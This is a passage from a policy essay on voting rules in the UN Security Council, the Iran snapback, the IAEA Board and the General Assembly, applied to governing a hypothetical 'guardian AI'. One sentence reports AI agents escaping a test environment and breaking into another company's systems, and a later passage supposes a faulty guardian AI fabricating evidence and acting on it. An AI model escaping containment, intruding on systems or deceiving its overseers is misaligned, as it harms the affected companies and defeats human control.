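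This gives the permanent five a collective problem. If one of them gave up its veto while the other four kept theirs, its vote would decide the outcome in only 210 cases, or 1.3%, and it would lose its protection. If all five gave up their vetoes, each would decide the outcome more often than now. A government that cared mainly about getting things done might agree to give up the veto jointly, but no government would gain by going first. This difference between acting alone and acting together doesn't depend on treating all votes as equally likely. The founders of a governing body would face the same problem, and could avoid it only by settling every member's veto at the same time.

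### The vetoes members have cast

The permanent members had cast 323 vetoes by autumn 2025, about four a year, according to *Preparing the UN Security Council for Today's Challenges* (Wang, 2025). Henry Huiyao Wang, president of the Center for China and Globalization, a Chinese think tank, attributes 159 to the Soviet Union and Russia, 93 to the United States, 32 to the United Kingdom, 21 to China and 18 to France. These figures add up to the total, so a draft that two members vetoed counts twice. Britain and France have not used the veto since 1989, while Russia and the United States have used it often in recent years.

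Russia has blocked the Council's response to its war in Ukraine since 2022, often as the only member voting against. In September 2022 it vetoed a draft condemning its referendums in occupied Ukrainian territory, which had ten votes in favour. The Council did pass a resolution on the war in February 2025, written by the United States, that called for a swift end to the conflict without blaming Russia. European members tried to add support for Ukraine's territorial integrity, but Russia vetoed their amendments. The final text received ten votes, and the five European members other than Russia abstained.

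The United States has done the same for Israel. It vetoed a Brazilian draft on humanitarian access to Gaza in October 2023 and a call for a ceasefire that December, even after the Secretary-General had invoked Article 99, his rarely used power to bring a threat to the Council's attention. It vetoed an Algerian draft in February 2024, another draft that November, and two more in June and September 2025, both of which the other fourteen members supported. Russia and China vetoed an American draft in March 2024.

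In November 2025 the Council endorsed President Trump's plan for Gaza and authorised an international force there, by 13 votes with Russia and China abstaining. The United States had drafted this resolution too. In both wars, the permanent member closest to one side blocked other countries' texts until it could put forward its own or one it could accept. A veto thus gives its holder considerable control over what the Council eventually says, which counting the winning combinations does not measure.

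No Council sanctions regime has ever targeted a permanent member. A governing body with the same veto rule would probably direct its guardian AI only at countries without a veto and without a close ally that had one. The leading AI companies are in the United States and China, which both have vetoes, so the most likely places for a rival superintelligence would be out of the guardian AI's reach.

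### Drafts that never reach a vote

Veto counts leave out proposals that were dropped or changed before a vote. Wang describes how diplomats learn privately that a permanent member will veto their draft, then either abandon it or remove the language that member dislikes. Nobody can count these cases reliably, because the conversations are confidential and a sponsor may have had other reasons to give up.

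In the most famous example, it is unclear whether the threat of a veto decided the outcome. In March 2003 the United States and Britain abandoned a draft resolution that would have cleared the way for war against Iraq, after France threatened to veto it. They blamed France, but they probably did not have the nine votes needed to pass it either. They invaded Iraq without the resolution.

The same filtering explains why the Council passes more resolutions than a power to act of 2.6% would suggest. It adopts dozens a year, most of them unanimously, because sponsors rarely ask for a vote they expect to lose. A high pass rate is therefore weak evidence that the veto is harmless. In a body directing a guardian AI, other members might never formally propose that the AI inspect a laboratory in a country with a veto, and the voting record would not show this.

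A strong state can act without a Security Council resolution, as the invasion of Iraq showed, so a threatened veto often determines only whether an action has the UN's approval. In a body directing a guardian AI, no member could get around a veto, because none could do alone what the AI does.

### The case for the veto

Defenders of the veto say it keeps the great powers inside the organisation. The United States never joined the League of Nations. Germany and Japan announced their withdrawal in 1933, Italy followed in 1937, and the League expelled the Soviet Union in 1939 for attacking Finland. No permanent member has left the United Nations. Each has lost General Assembly votes on matters it cared about, but the Council has never been able to bind any of them against its will.

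They also argue that the veto stops the Council from starting a war between great powers. Without it, nine members could order the others to use force against a nuclear-armed state, and the order would either fail or lead to a catastrophe. On this view, the founders intended deadlocks like the one over Ukraine, because a binding order to fight Russia would be worse.

The Korean War offers some support. In June 1950 the Council called on members to help South Korea repel the North's invasion, which it could do because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings over China's seat, still held by the Nationalist government in Taiwan. By the end of the year, troops from the People's Republic of China, which had no seat and no veto, were fighting an American-led UN force. But China entered the war because American troops were approaching its border, and it might have done so however the Council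 had voted.

The evidence for the wider claim is weaker still. The permanent members also had nuclear weapons for most of the period, which gave them a strong reason not to fight each other directly. The veto may have helped, but eight decades of history are not enough to separate its effect from that of deterrence. The argument about membership is more convincing, because governments said in 1945 that they would not join without the veto.

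The argument that vetoes help prevent war would apply to a guardian AI mainly while it was being built. During that time, a nuclear-armed state that expected to be outvoted would have less reason to attack the project if it held a veto.

### Ways around a veto

The Soviet Union ended its boycott of the Council in August 1950 and began vetoing resolutions on Korea. That November the General Assembly responded with the Uniting for Peace resolution, which lets the Assembly recommend collective measures, including armed force, if disagreement among the permanent members prevents the Council from acting on a threat to peace. Nine Council members can call an emergency session of the Assembly, and the vote is procedural, so no permanent member can veto it.

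Wang counts the Suez crisis of 1956 as the first major test. Britain and France invaded Egypt alongside Israel and vetoed action in the Council. The Assembly then met in emergency session and created UNEF I, the first UN peacekeeping force. Wang treats this as proof that the UN can get around a deadlock. It worked because Egypt agreed to admit the force, and because Britain, France and Israel agreed to leave under heavy American pressure. In 1967 Egypt withdrew its consent and the force left.

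The Council used the Uniting for Peace procedure again three days after the invasion of Ukraine. Russia voted against calling an emergency session, but its vote did not count as a veto, and on 2 March 2022 the Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw. Russia ignored the demand. In December 2023, four days after an American veto, 153 states in the Assembly voted to demand a ceasefire in Gaza, but the war went on. The Assembly can only recommend, so the procedure works when the states concerned are willing to comply. A guardian AI could carry out a recommendation as easily as an order. If it were instructed to act on the larger assembly's recommendations, an equivalent procedure in its governing body would remove the veto altogether.

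Since April 2022 the Assembly has also met to debate every veto within ten working days. Liechtenstein led the campaign for this rule, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. The member that cast the veto can explain itself but does not have to change its position. The United States cast all six of its vetoes on the Gaza fighting after the rule took effect, so any embarrassment the debates caused did not stop it from using the veto.

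France and Mexico proposed that the permanent members voluntarily suspend the veto in cases of mass atrocity, an idea that Wang dates to 2013. A group of states working on Council reform later drew up a code of conduct with a similar aim, and more than 120 countries support it. Neither is binding, and both are hard to apply when a permanent member denies that an atrocity is happening.

Wang's own plan would let other states override a single veto. He would enlarge the Council to 21 members drawn from the G20, a group of large economies that now includes the African Union and the European Union. A resolution vetoed by one permanent member would still pass with the votes of the other four, two thirds of the new members and two thirds of the General Assembly. Any two permanent members could still block it. The resolutions that the United States vetoed in June and September 2025 would have met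 the condition on the other four, since all of them voted in favour. The resolution that Russia vetoed in February 2022 probably would not have, because China abstained.

Requiring two vetoes instead of one to block a decision in the present Council, leaving the Assembly aside, would raise the number of winning combinations from 848 to 4,038, or 12.3% of all possible combinations. That is almost as many as if only two members had vetoes, yet a permanent member could still block a decision if one of the other four joined it. The rule would be hard to adopt because an amendment to the Charter needs ratification by two thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members, so each of them can veto any limit on its veto. Wang says they have nothing to fear from his plan, but Russia or the United States could reasonably see it as aimed at them.

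### The snapback on Iran

In 2015 the Council found a way to take away the effect of a veto without amending the Charter. Iran had agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme, and in return the Council was to lift its sanctions. Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to bring the sanctions back. Resolution 2231 dealt with this by changing what the Council would vote on:

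1. A state taking part in the agreement notifies the Council that it believes Iran is in serious breach.
2. A member submits a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes on the draft, which needs nine votes and no veto, like any other substantive resolution.
4. If no such resolution passes within thirty days of the notification, the old sanctions apply again.

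A veto could therefore end the relief but not preserve it. An ordinary resolution to restore sanctions would pass in 848 of the 32,768 combinations. Under the snapback, the resolution is instead to continue the relief, so sanctions return in all but 848 combinations, or 97.4% of the total, although every member has the same vote.

Resolution 2231 left open who could start the snapback of sanctions. The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 but tried to use the snapback in August 2020, claiming that the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members rejected the claim, and the Council's president took no action. The United States announced that the sanctions were back, but most countries ignored the announcement.

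On 28 August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice. Iran had far exceeded the agreed limits on enriched uranium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had already found it in breach of its safeguards obligations. The three countries offered to postpone the deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors and resumed negotiations. On 19 September the Council voted on a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported it, nine members opposed it, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, which failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT on 28 September.

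Neither draft needed a veto to fail, because each fell five votes short of the required nine. The default still decided the outcome. If the nine opponents had needed to pass a resolution restoring the sanctions, they would have had just enough votes, but Russia or China could have vetoed it.

Iran, Russia and China called the snapback invalid. They argued that the Europeans had already broken the agreement by not delivering its economic benefits, and in October they declared that Resolution 2231 had expired. The snapback had legally restored the sanctions, but governments still had to enforce them, and two permanent members, Russia and China, said they would not. Those two could also obstruct the committee that normally supervises Council sanctions, because it decides by consensus.

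The snapback deliberately used an effect that earlier sanctions had produced by accident. In the 1990s the United States and Britain were able to keep sanctions on Iraq in place for years because the original resolutions had no end date and either country could veto lifting them. Lawyers call this the reverse veto. A veto can also end a measure that needs renewal. The mandate of the experts who monitored and reported violations of the sanctions on North Korea had to be renewed every year, and in March 2024 Russia, which was receiving North Korean weapons, vetoed the renewal. That ended the panel, but the sanctions remain because any permanent member can veto their repeal.

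A governing body could use the same device for exceptions to a guardian AI's prohibitions. Suppose it allowed one country to run a large AI training project under inspection. If any member complained, the permission would lapse after a fixed time unless the body voted to continue it, so the country's allies could not use a veto to preserve it. However, a false complaint could also end the permission. Under Resolution 2231, the complaining state only had to believe there was a serious breach, and France, Britain or the United States could have ended Iran's sanctions relief alone even if Iran had complied fully. The resolution's thirty-day period would also be much too long for a project close to superintelligence. But since the guardian AI would enforce the result, no government could keep the permission in force by ignoring it, as Russia and China tried to do with Iran's sanctions relief.

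### The Council's meeting on AI in September 2026

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, under a British presidency, and its second in December 2024, under an American one (Security Council Report, *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*, 2025). France convened a meeting on AI on 23 September 2026. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Security Council Report, describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. That July, AI agents belonging to the American company OpenAI had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

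Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that no member could contain this threat alone. He argued that no company or country should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm, and that governments should license the most advanced systems as they license medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all", but he did not say how everyone should make them.

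Three company heads also spoke. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and that accountable governments should help shape them. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face worried more that only a few companies and countries would have powerful AI, and recommended open-source models. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed common testing standards and narrow agreements that every member state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. His suggestion suits a body in which any of five members can veto a decision. It resembles Baruch's last compromise, a short list of offences that everyone accepts in advance, but without Baruch's demand that nobody could veto the penalties.

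The United States opposed any global authority. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said it "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control", repeating what Trump had told the General Assembly a day earlier. MeriTalk, a news outlet covering government technology, reports that Kratsios accepted international dialogue but wanted each country's own representatives to regulate AI. According to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, he thought the Council should only share good practice. Trump had said the United States was leading China by a lot and intended to stay ahead. The United States had offered an international authority in 1946 because it expected to lose its nuclear monopoly, but in 2026 it expected to keep its lead and saw no reason to share control.

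China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported a global framework with the UN as its main channel and more say for developing countries. He also attacked exclusive technology blocs and countries that force others to take sides, according to *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. He promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China initiated in Shanghai and calls the first intergovernmental organisation for AI. He said nothing about who would vote on binding rules. More say for developing countries suggests a body like the General Assembly, but China has never offered to give up its veto in the Council, and a framework run through the UN would let it keep that veto over any decision that involved force. At a later Council debate on technology and conflict, Fu repeated that the UN should be the main channel, as the Egyptian outlet El Balad reported in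 *الصين*.

Russia was closer to the United States than to China on this point. Its deputy ambassador said that each state should decide its own controls on AI and that governments should talk by consensus (尚 and 谭, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026), which gives every participant a veto. France asked for common rules within the UN, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the early atomic age. Britain wanted a single set of global standards but planned to pursue them through the G20, which it chairs in 2027 (AsiaOne, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). The G20 works by consensus and cannot compel anyone. The Council's meeting ended without an agreement.

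### The call for a new institution

Two days before the meeting, 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission published a joint appeal initiated by Finland and Norway (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before releasing their most advanced models, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches agreed levels of capability. The countries that signed included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates.

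None of the Security Council's five permanent members signed the appeal for global oversight of frontier AI. Of its ten elected members in 2026, only Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia did. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists Japan and India among the absent AI powers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the appeal, but *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) points out that it binds nobody, creates no agency and sets no capability thresholds. It contains no voting rule either. An institution that can only bring states together may not need a strict one, but the appeal leaves those states to decide what to do when a threshold is crossed.

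The signatories could found such an institution by treaty without the Council, and no one could veto that, but they could not inspect American or Chinese laboratories without permission. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group campaigning against an AI race, asks every country to license AI systems, make companies liable for harm and shut those that fail basic safety requirements out of its market. These measures need no international vote. A country with a large market might change what companies do in this way, but a government that treats AI as a race it has to win could tell its laboratories to carry on without foreign customers.

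The two countries with the most advanced AI have been negotiating with each other instead. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that before Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Washington on 24 September, their governments had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control. The next day the United States announced an incident channel and a continuing dialogue, Axios reported. Each government has a veto in a two-country dialogue because both must agree, and neither has to persuade seven other Council members.

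## The IAEA Board of Governors, which votes without a veto

Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear technology and to check that nobody diverted nuclear material to weapons. Its 35-member Board of Governors supervises the inspectors, and no member has a veto. A simple majority can find that a state has broken its obligations, even if China, Russia or the United States objects. But the Board can do very little to that state beyond reporting the breach to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

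### Who gets a seat

Under the IAEA's Statute, the outgoing Board each year designates the ten member states most advanced in atomic technology, plus the most advanced member from each of eight world regions not represented among those ten. Three regions currently qualify, which brings the designated members to 13. The General Conference, in which every member state sits, elects the other 22 for two-year terms. Latin America gets five of these seats, Western Europe and Africa four each, Eastern Europe three, the Middle East and South Asia two, South East Asia and the Pacific one, and the Far East one. The last two seats can each go to any of several regions.

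Elected members cannot stand again immediately, but the Board can designate the same countries every year. All five permanent members of the Security Council keep their seats this way.

Governments were arguing about this formula before the Agency existed. Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, quotes an Indian delegate who warned in 1956 that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would create "a colonial situation". African and Middle Eastern states believed that an unwritten agreement promised them one of the floating seats, but their candidate lost the first election in 1957. After further defeats for these states, the Board let Ghana and Tunisia take part without votes, which some members called second-class membership. The Soviet Union complained of an automatic Western majority and in 1961 wanted to divide the Board equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral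 countries.

The Board has grown from 23 members to 35, but not since a 1984 amendment made room for China. An amendment takes effect for everyone once two thirds of the General Conference approve it and two thirds of all members accept it. No state can veto an amendment, whereas any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a change to the UN Charter. A 1999 amendment that would enlarge the Board to 43 seats is still not in force. Mayhew counts 68 acceptances by 2025, when it needed 120, and the number needed rises as new countries join. Twelve countries belong to no regional group and so cannot be elected to the Board. The founders of a governing body for a guardian AI should therefore expect their first allocation of seats to last for decades, even if nobody can veto a change to it.

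### Majorities and abstentions

Each Board member has one vote. The IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* require a two-thirds majority to set the budget, appoint the Director General, change the rules, or reopen a decision less than four months old. Nearly everything else needs a simple majority, including a finding of non-compliance, which means that a state has breached its obligations to the Agency. The Board can also decide, by simple majority, that other categories of question require a two-thirds majority. A proposal fails if the vote is tied.

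Only yes and no votes count towards these majorities. At least 24 members must be present, but if 20 of them abstain, a proposal can pass by three votes to one. In June 2011 the Board found that Syria had secretly built a reactor. The vote was 17 to 6 with 11 abstentions, with fewer than half the Board's members in favour. The Security Council needs nine yes votes out of fifteen, so an abstention there makes a resolution harder to pass. On the Board, a government that dislikes a proposal but does not want a quarrel can abstain, which makes the proposal easier to pass than a no vote would.

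If all 35 members vote yes or no, exactly half of the possible combinations of votes pass a proposal, compared with 2.6% in the Security Council. A member's vote decides the outcome in 13.6% of the ways the other 34 can vote, compared with 5.2% for a permanent member of the Council. But because Board members have no veto, a member that switched from yes to no would block the proposal in only 13.6% of the combinations that would otherwise pass it.

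Each member state has one vote in the General Conference, which needs a two-thirds majority for financial questions, amendments to the Statute and suspending a member's rights. The Board must first recommend any suspension. The Conference approves the budget and the choice of Director General. It can discuss any nuclear matter within the Agency's scope and make recommendations, but it cannot overrule the Board on whether a state has complied. It also approves most of the Agency's reports to the United Nations, but the Statute exempts reports of non-compliance, so a state's allies in the Conference cannot delay them.

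### From consensus to recorded votes

Board members usually negotiate a text until everyone can accept it, then adopt it without a vote. Diplomats call this habit the "spirit of Vienna", after the city where the Agency is based. The Board adopted its first resolutions on Iran's hidden nuclear work this way, from 2003 to August 2005.

Consensus works like a veto for every member, but only for as long as the sponsors of a text prefer unity to getting their wording. If one government holds out for too much, they can ask for a vote and win with a majority. The holdout knows this while it is negotiating, so it has less bargaining power than a country with a formal veto. Since 2005 the sponsors of resolutions on Iran have mostly asked for votes. The most important ones are these:

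| Date | For | Against | Abstained | Voting against | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 | Venezuela | Found Iran in non-compliance |
| 4 February 2006 | 27 | 3 | 5 | Cuba, Syria, Venezuela | Reported Iran to the Security Council |
| 12 June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Burkina Faso, China, Russia | Found Iran in non-compliance again |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | China, Niger, Russia | Demanded information on Iran's uranium |
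| 10 June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | China, Niger, Russia | Repeated the demand |
| 9 September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | China, Niger, Russia | Reported Iran to the Security Council |

All six would also have passed if the Board required two thirds of the votes cast. But if it required yes votes from 60% of its 35 members, the same share as the Security Council, a resolution would need 21, and both 2025 resolutions would have failed. Whether abstentions count against a resolution can matter more than whether the threshold is one half or two thirds.

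### What followed the votes on Iran

The Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council but sets no deadline. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it in February 2006, after Iran had restarted its enrichment research. Russia and China abstained on the finding but voted for the report. Iran then stopped allowing the more intrusive inspections that it had accepted voluntarily. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed several rounds of sanctions when Iran did not comply (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The first sanctions came in December 2006, 15 months after the Board's finding.

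The June 2025 finding concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to explain nuclear material at sites it had not declared. The next day Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran suspended cooperation by law in July. In September Iran and the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. On 20 November, the day the Board passed its next resolution, Iran declared the Cairo agreement over, according to a Grossi report published by the Iranian site Tabnak.

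Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Board members that the June resolution had given political cover for the attacks, which he said followed within 24 hours (Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*). The American strikes came ten days later, and Israel almost certainly planned its campaign before the vote. But he was right that a Board finding can help governments that intend to act without the Security Council. The Board had voted on whether Iran had kept its obligations, and neither the Board nor the Council had authorised anyone to bomb Iran.

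In June 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany left a referral out of their draft resolution, although Western officials had discussed one (JNS, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*, 2026). In the resolution, the Board regretted that Iran had not remedied its non-compliance over the previous 12 months (Anews, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Irans uranium stocks*, 2026). Three months later, two members that had abstained seem to have switched to voting yes, and the Board made the referral, 15 months after finding Iran non-compliant.

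The referral has achieved very little so far. On 17 September Russia and China vetoed an American draft in the Council to extend the work of experts who monitor the sanctions on Iran. The draft had 11 votes in favour and two abstentions (Massoud, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026)). The United States then said it would pursue an independent monitoring panel (The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026)). Russia and China could not keep the subject off the Council's agenda in October, because that vote was procedural and could not be vetoed. Grossi told the Council that Iran still had not let inspectors verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026)). Iran still had not done so by 18 November. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information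 on nuclear material* (2026) reports that Iran had told the Agency inspections could not resume until the American military threat was gone.

The Board can also outvote a permanent member of the UN Security Council on a resolution about that member's own conduct. In November 2022 it called on Russia to withdraw from the Ukrainian nuclear power station at Zaporizhzhia, which Russian troops had occupied since March. Interfax's *IAEA Board of Governors passes resolution calling on Russia to withdraw* (2022) reports the Russian mission's complaint that the resolution went beyond the Agency's mandate. The Statute does not require members to abstain from votes on their own conduct, so Russia was able to vote against the resolution, as did China. It passed by 24 votes to 2, but Russian troops did not withdraw.

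### North Korea

Samples that inspectors took in North Korea in 1992 indicated that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The Agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. On 1 April 1993 the Board voted 28 to 2, with 4 abstentions, to find North Korea in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. China and Libya voted against.

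The Council asked North Korea to reconsider and imposed no sanctions. China abstained, and diplomats expected it to veto anything stronger. In June 1994 the Board used its own power to suspend most technical assistance to North Korea, which responded by leaving the Agency. A bilateral deal with the United States later that year froze the plutonium programme until 2002. After the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in February 2003 the Board referred it to the Council a second time, by 31 votes to none with Cuba and Russia abstaining. The Council still took no action, and imposed sanctions only in October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test.

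The veto alone does not explain the failure to stop North Korea. North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, which made the American government wary of a war over the reactor in 1994. From 2006 to 2017 the Security Council passed repeated rounds of sanctions, with China and Russia voting in favour, and North Korea kept building weapons. The Board had found North Korea in non-compliance by an overwhelming majority 13 years before its first nuclear test, but other governments had no way of stopping a determined government without consequences they were unwilling to accept.

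### Why great powers accept a Board without a veto

Great powers lose little by submitting to majority votes in the Board because it can impose only mild penalties. It can cut off the Agency's assistance, ask for materials back and recommend that the General Conference suspend a member's rights. Harsher penalties go through the Security Council, where Russia and China used their vetoes eight days after the Board outvoted them on Iran in September 2026.

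Another reason is that the Board's inspections are aimed mainly at countries other than the Council's five permanent members. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons, and the permanent members are the five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises. They have voluntarily opened only some of their civilian facilities to inspection, so the Board has little occasion to find any of them in non-compliance with a safeguards agreement (a state's agreement on inspections). They also sit on the Board every year and can watch it weigh the evidence.

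The division of labour has some value for weaker states too. A majority finding puts the facts on the record even if a great power protects the violator, and other governments can act on them by restricting trade or refusing nuclear exports. In March 2003 the Agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The United States invaded anyway, but everyone could compare his account with the American one, and his proved correct.

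None of this would reassure a great power in a body governing AI, because inspectors would have to look first at American and Chinese laboratories. The body's board would routinely have to rule on whether the United States or China was in breach, which the IAEA Board has almost never had to do. The two countries might tolerate such a board if it had no power to punish, but they would not tolerate one that commanded a guardian AI.

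### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed something like an IAEA for projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. It would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They wanted it to focus on existential risk and let individual countries decide matters such as what an AI may say. This resembles a guardian AI's narrow mandate, except that the agency would have no means of enforcement of its own. António Guterres supported the idea a few weeks later and added that only member states could create such an agency. Neither proposal included a voting rule.

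Later work is more detailed about what the agency would do than about who would control it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and colleagues, compares four possible institutions, from a scientific panel to a joint research project, one of which would set standards and could monitor compliance. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has suggested combining a shared research centre with an IAEA-like monitor and a body of many countries that would have a say in how the systems are used. His proposal comes closest to the IAEA's separation of inspecting from deciding, though he did not say how the body of countries would make decisions. The next detailed proposals are draft treaties, which do set out boards and voting rules.

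Most of these proposals borrow the IAEA's inspectorate. The usual objection is that nuclear inspection depends on physical material such as uranium, which inspectors can weigh and check against a state's records. An AI model, by contrast, weighs nothing, and copying it leaves nothing missing. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, titled their 2023 critique *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*.

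Those who think inspection can work point out that training a leading model takes a very large number of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Yonadav Shavit, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), proposed that these chips record snapshots of the models they train, so that inspectors could use the records to find unreported training runs. In the same year, Mauricio Baker studied nuclear arms control for lessons about AI treaties and concluded that verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if governments prepared early. This answers the objection that inspectors would have nothing to count, but the answer weakens over time, because better methods let developers train a model of given ability with fewer chips, so inspectors need to detect ever smaller numbers of them.

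Inspection also took decades to mature. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors regularly visited the plants it had declared. Shils had identified this weakness in the Soviet proposals of 1947. The Board did not approve a model agreement giving inspectors wider access until 1997, and countries can still decline to sign it. Supporters of an IAEA for AI could reply that they would start with the stronger version, but it is unclear whether governments would accept it without a disaster first.

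The most serious objection is that an AI agency referring violations to the Security Council would run into the American and Chinese vetoes. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) tries to avoid this by proposing an international organisation to certify countries that regulate AI properly. Members would restrict trade with uncertified countries, so enforcement would not need a Council vote. It would work best against countries that need foreign chips or customers, and worst against those that make the chips.

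### If the body that finds the breach also commands the enforcer

A guardian AI could supply the enforcement that the IAEA lacks. Its governing body might receive the evidence, decide that a laboratory was building a rival superintelligence, and have the guardian disable it the same day. This would avoid delays like the 15 months between Iran's first non-compliance finding and sanctions, or the 13 years that North Korea gained.

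Combining the two powers would also make proposals easier to pass. If the members of the IAEA Board and the Security Council voted independently and every combination of votes were equally likely, a proposal would pass both bodies in 1.3% of cases. A single board deciding by simple majority would pass it in 50%. Many of the same governments sit on both bodies, so the real figures would differ, but a single board would still be more likely to pass a proposal. Seventeen of the 35 members, the number that carried the Syrian finding, would be enough to send the guardian into a country.

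Governments would also vote differently if finding a breach automatically set off enforcement. A government can now vote to find a breach and still oppose the punishment later. With automatic enforcement, a government that believed the evidence but feared the consequences would have to deny the evidence or accept the consequences. Because a vote on the facts would also be a vote on using force, great powers would ask for the same vetoes they have in the Security Council.

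States would also have more reason to obstruct inspectors if the inspecting body commanded the force, because every state would know that its disclosures might help plan an attack. Iran already argues, according to ABNA24's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, that the United States has access to inspectors' information and could use it to choose targets. The claim is difficult to check, and it is convenient for a government that is withholding information about its uranium. A guardian AI with its own worldwide surveillance might not need states' cooperation. But the governing body would then depend on the guardian to learn of breaches, and a faulty guardian could supply false evidence and act on it.

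The founders could separate the finding of a breach from the decision to intervene without copying the IAEA's delays. One board would establish the facts by simple majority, with no vetoes and with human inspectors who did not rely on the guardian's account. A second body would authorise the intervention under a stricter rule. For a short list of breaches agreed in advance, the first board's finding could trigger the guardian's response automatically unless the second body stopped it. This would be quick, but the first board's vote would then matter as much as a vote on force, and the great powers would again want a veto there.

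The Board's rule on reopening decisions would also need changing. A simple majority can find a state in breach, but for the next four months only a two-thirds majority can reopen that decision. If a governing body treated a stop order as a reconsideration, 18 of 35 members could start the dismantling of a laboratory and 23 could be too few to halt it.

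## One state, one vote in the UN General Assembly and the International Seabed Authority

The simplest voting rule for a governing body gives every state one vote, whatever its size. The UN General Assembly works this way, and so does the Assembly of the International Seabed Authority, which governs mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Powerful states have accepted equal votes in both, but on conditions that stop a majority of small states from forcing much on them.

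### The case for equal votes

The UN Charter rests on the "sovereign equality" of its members. The eighteenth-century Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel argued that a small republic is as sovereign as a powerful kingdom, just as a dwarf is as much a man as a giant. If no state has authority over another, none has an obvious claim to extra votes. Equal votes also help states that have no army or large market to bargain with.

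The rule is also easy to set up, because the founders need no formula for allocating votes. Formulas go out of date and are hard to revise. Forethought notes that the International Monetary Fund's shares give the United States too many votes and China too few, and that the 85% majority requirement is blocking any change.

Forethought warns that if each person had a vote, a country could take over the body after AGI by multiplying its population very quickly, with digital citizens or artificial wombs. Giving each state one vote removes that incentive, but a government could still gain votes by splitting its territory into several states. Stalin did something similar in 1945, when he secured separate UN seats for the Soviet republics of Ukraine and Byelorussia, which voted with Moscow. The UN has since grown from 51 members to 193. It admits new members only on the Security Council's recommendation,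 so any permanent member can veto an applicant. A governing body with equal votes would also need to control admissions, and whoever did so would influence later majorities.

### What a majority can do in the General Assembly

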